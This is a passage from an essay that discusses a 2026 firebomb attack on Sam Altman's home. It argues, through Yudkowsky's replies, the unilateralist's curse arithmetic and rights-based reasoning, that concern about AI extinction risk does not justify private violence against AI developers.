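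He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May. His public defender called the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026) and said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis. A judge then set a preliminary hearing for August 19 (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). The claims about what he did and why remain allegations until a court rules on them.

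GNET (2026), a research network that studies extremism and technology, sees the attack as part of a quiet escalation of anti-technology violence over several years. But the other cases it lists from that spring are based largely on allegations, and some had little to do with AI.

Campaigners condemned the attack at once. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) calls violence against anyone "antithetical to everything we stand for". PauseAI said the suspect had posted 34 messages on its public chat server over about two years, none explicitly calling for violence, and had never held a role in the group or attended its events. The head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).

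Some commentators still blame the way campaigners and AI executives talk. Tech Policy Press' *Less apocalyptic rhetoric can help mitigate anti-tech violence* asks AI leaders to be open about the risks while avoiding "doomerism". It is reasonable to ask people who describe a terrible danger to reject violence when they do so, but asking them to understate a danger they believe in would be unreasonable, because the public needs to hear about a risk to decide what to do about it.

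### Does a high estimate of the danger imply violence?

Critics say that the campaigners' beliefs lead to violence, even if the campaigners don't want them to. Dossier's *AI doomers built a radical ideology* states the principle as "The larger the harm, the more extreme the justified response", and asks what a consistent utilitarian should do once she thinks institutions have failed.

1. AI development has a substantial chance of killing everyone.
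2. People may infringe rights to avert a catastrophe of that size.
3. Lawful means have failed.
4. Therefore people may use force against AI developers.

Some critics argue that because step 4 is awful, step 1 must be false. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, replies that the danger of a technology doesn't depend on what somebody might do after hearing about it. Others use the argument as a taunt. *You can't trust violence*, a post by someone who warned AI companies about the missing Stop AI leader, complains about people who say that anyone who truly believed in the danger would already be attacking the companies.

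The conclusion doesn't follow, because the argument lacks the premise that force would avert the catastrophe. Likewise, if the immune woman's tissue were useless, doctors who killed her would have no defence, however deadly the virus was.

Yudkowsky, whose estimate of the danger is about as high as anyone's, thinks private attacks would achieve nothing. If one company's head changed his mind and tried to shut it down, investors would replace him. If one company collapsed, others would buy its chips and hire its researchers, and developers in other countries would continue. Closing one coal plant leaves slightly less carbon in the air, but stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity. It would at best delay the same outcome a little. He compares the attacker to a parent who kills puppies in desperation because his child has cancer, which is terrible and does nothing to help the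 child.

This may be a little too strong. A commenter on the essay distinguishes the claim that violence doesn't help at all from the claim that it helps less than peaceful action, and a short delay could matter if a treaty were close. But an attack could also make a treaty less likely. Yudkowsky says that statistics favour nonviolent movements, and another commenter cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues of experiments in which people read about protests. Reading about nonviolent protest made people more favourable to the cause (by 0.25 standard deviations), while reading about violent protest had no clear effect (−0.04, 95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.12). So violent protest seems to lose the support that peaceful protest would gain, though these experiments don't establish that it also reduces existing support.

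The third premise is also false, because campaigners can still vote, sue, lobby and march. Yudkowsky reports telling the proponents of a national ban on new data centres that foreign ones would be just as dangerous. They later added a restriction on exporting chips, and he thinks his comment may have contributed. Persuasion is slow and may fail, but it has not failed yet, because it is still changing draft laws.

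The security guard at Altman's home was a bystander on any account of liability. An executive is a harder case, because someone who knowingly exposes billions of people to a serious risk may be liable to be stopped by others. But Nozick allowed a defender only as much force as she needs to prevent the harm. Killing a reckless executive whom the company would replace within a week would not prevent the harm, so it can't count as defence.

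Finally, nobody has appointed the attacker to decide when force is justified. Critics call Yudkowsky inconsistent for condemning a man with a firebomb when he would let states bomb a data centre. He answers that lawful force is "predictable" and "avoidable" because it comes from a few sources whose rules people can learn. An executive can avoid it by obeying the law, but he can't avoid private attackers this way, because each has a different view about what he must do to be safe. This difference is real, but it does little to justify killing a cleaner in an airstrike, and Yudkowsky concedes that predictable laws can be unjust.

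One commenter objects that being a state is not the same as following rules. In the English Civil War, Parliament claimed to uphold norms that the king was breaking, which shows that legitimate force need not come from the existing government. But Parliament debated in public and answered to at least some of the people it claimed to represent, unlike someone acting alone on his own estimate of extinction risk.

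### The unilateralist's curse

Sincere people who act on their own judgment also create a statistical problem, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that several people care only about the common good, and each could take a drastic step that would do more harm than good. Each person estimates the step's value with some error, and the step happens if even one of them overestimates it badly enough to act.

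Let each of n people have a 5% chance of wrongly judging the act justified, independently of the others. The chance that all of them judge correctly is 0.95^n, so the chance that at least one acts is

1 − 0.95^n.

| People who could act | Chance that at least one wrongly acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

Five per cent is surely too high for people who worry about AI, nearly all of whom reject violence. But there are many of them. Even if only 50,000 were in a position to act and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would act would be above 99%.

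The formula assumes that people make mistakes independently. If a hundred people all relied on the same misleading article, they would tend to be right or wrong together. In the extreme case, either all hundred would make the mistake or none would, and the chance that anyone acts would stay at 5%. Campaigners read many of the same essays, so the true chance that at least one of a hundred acts is somewhere between 5% and 99.4%.

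Independence also explains why consulting others helps. If five people act only when a majority approves, a mistaken action requires at least three of them to err at once, which lowers its chance from 23% to about 0.1%. If they all share one mistake, voting doesn't protect against it.

Bostrom and colleagues therefore propose a *principle of conformity*, which says that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. They could pool their evidence, or ask what the act would be worth if everyone else had judged it a bad idea. They could also defer to a vote or to existing law while still disagreeing, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought".

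The obvious counterexample is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the principle more generally. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful unilateral acts better than failed ones, and that the vote could include outsiders whom the act affects. Ellsberg might have won that wider vote, but it is hard to imagine a firebomber winning it. A leak also lets readers judge the document for themselves, whereas an attack that kills a guard imposes a decision nobody can reverse.

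The same arithmetic applies to AI developers. If ten companies could each build a superintelligence and each decides for itself whether it is safe, the most optimistic one will go ahead. This is a good reason for a public rule that binds all ten, but it doesn't support another group of people acting on their own estimates.

### If force would work

Someone could accept all of this but object that it is only practical. According to a commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, people asked Yudkowsky after the attack on Altman's home whether terrorism would be worth it if it could stop AI. He said he hadn't claimed it would be, and pointed them to an essay he had written long before.

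Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* that humans run on "corrupted hardware". People evolved to believe sincerely that they were breaking rules for the good of the tribe when they were serving themselves. The feeling that a murder would be for the best is therefore poor evidence that it would be, and people need a rule such as "do not murder even for the good of the tribe". If a philosopher stipulates that killing one person will certainly save five, a person can answer that no human could know this.

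Yudkowsky himself thinks that answer is a dodge, because the world can force such choices on people. He also says that his rule is still consequentialist, since consequences justify the rule rather than each act, and that an AI with well-calibrated judgment might rightly sacrifice one person to save five. So his prohibition fits the view that people should treat killing the innocent as wrong, whether or not it always is. It protects the guard only because attackers are unreliable judges, so it would not apply to an attacker whose judgment was reliable.

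A believer in rights starts from the guard's right not to be burned to death, which he would have even if burning him slowed AI development. This matters because the practical reply depends on numbers that nobody can measure. If eight billion lives are at stake, an attack that killed one person would only have to lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 8 billion to prevent as many expected deaths as it caused. But nobody can show whether an attack would raise or lower that risk, and the same is true of an assassination meant to make nuclear war slightly less likely. An absolutist would rule out the attack either way, while a threshold deontologist would allow it only if the benefit were vastly larger than the harm, the evidence for it were good and no milder means were available. Until someone meets those conditions, the guard's right holds in full, and the attacker can't shift the burden of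 proof by saying that his plan might have helped.

Whether the conditions are met depends on facts, which can change. If one killing were certain to end the danger everywhere and for good, and nothing else would, a threshold deontologist would have to treat it like the operation on the immune woman. But no attack on a company resembles that case, since development would continue in other companies and other countries. Someone who becomes more convinced that AI is deadly has no more reason to think an attack would end the danger, just as a doctor who becomes more certain that the virus will kill has no more reason to think the woman's tissue contains a cure.
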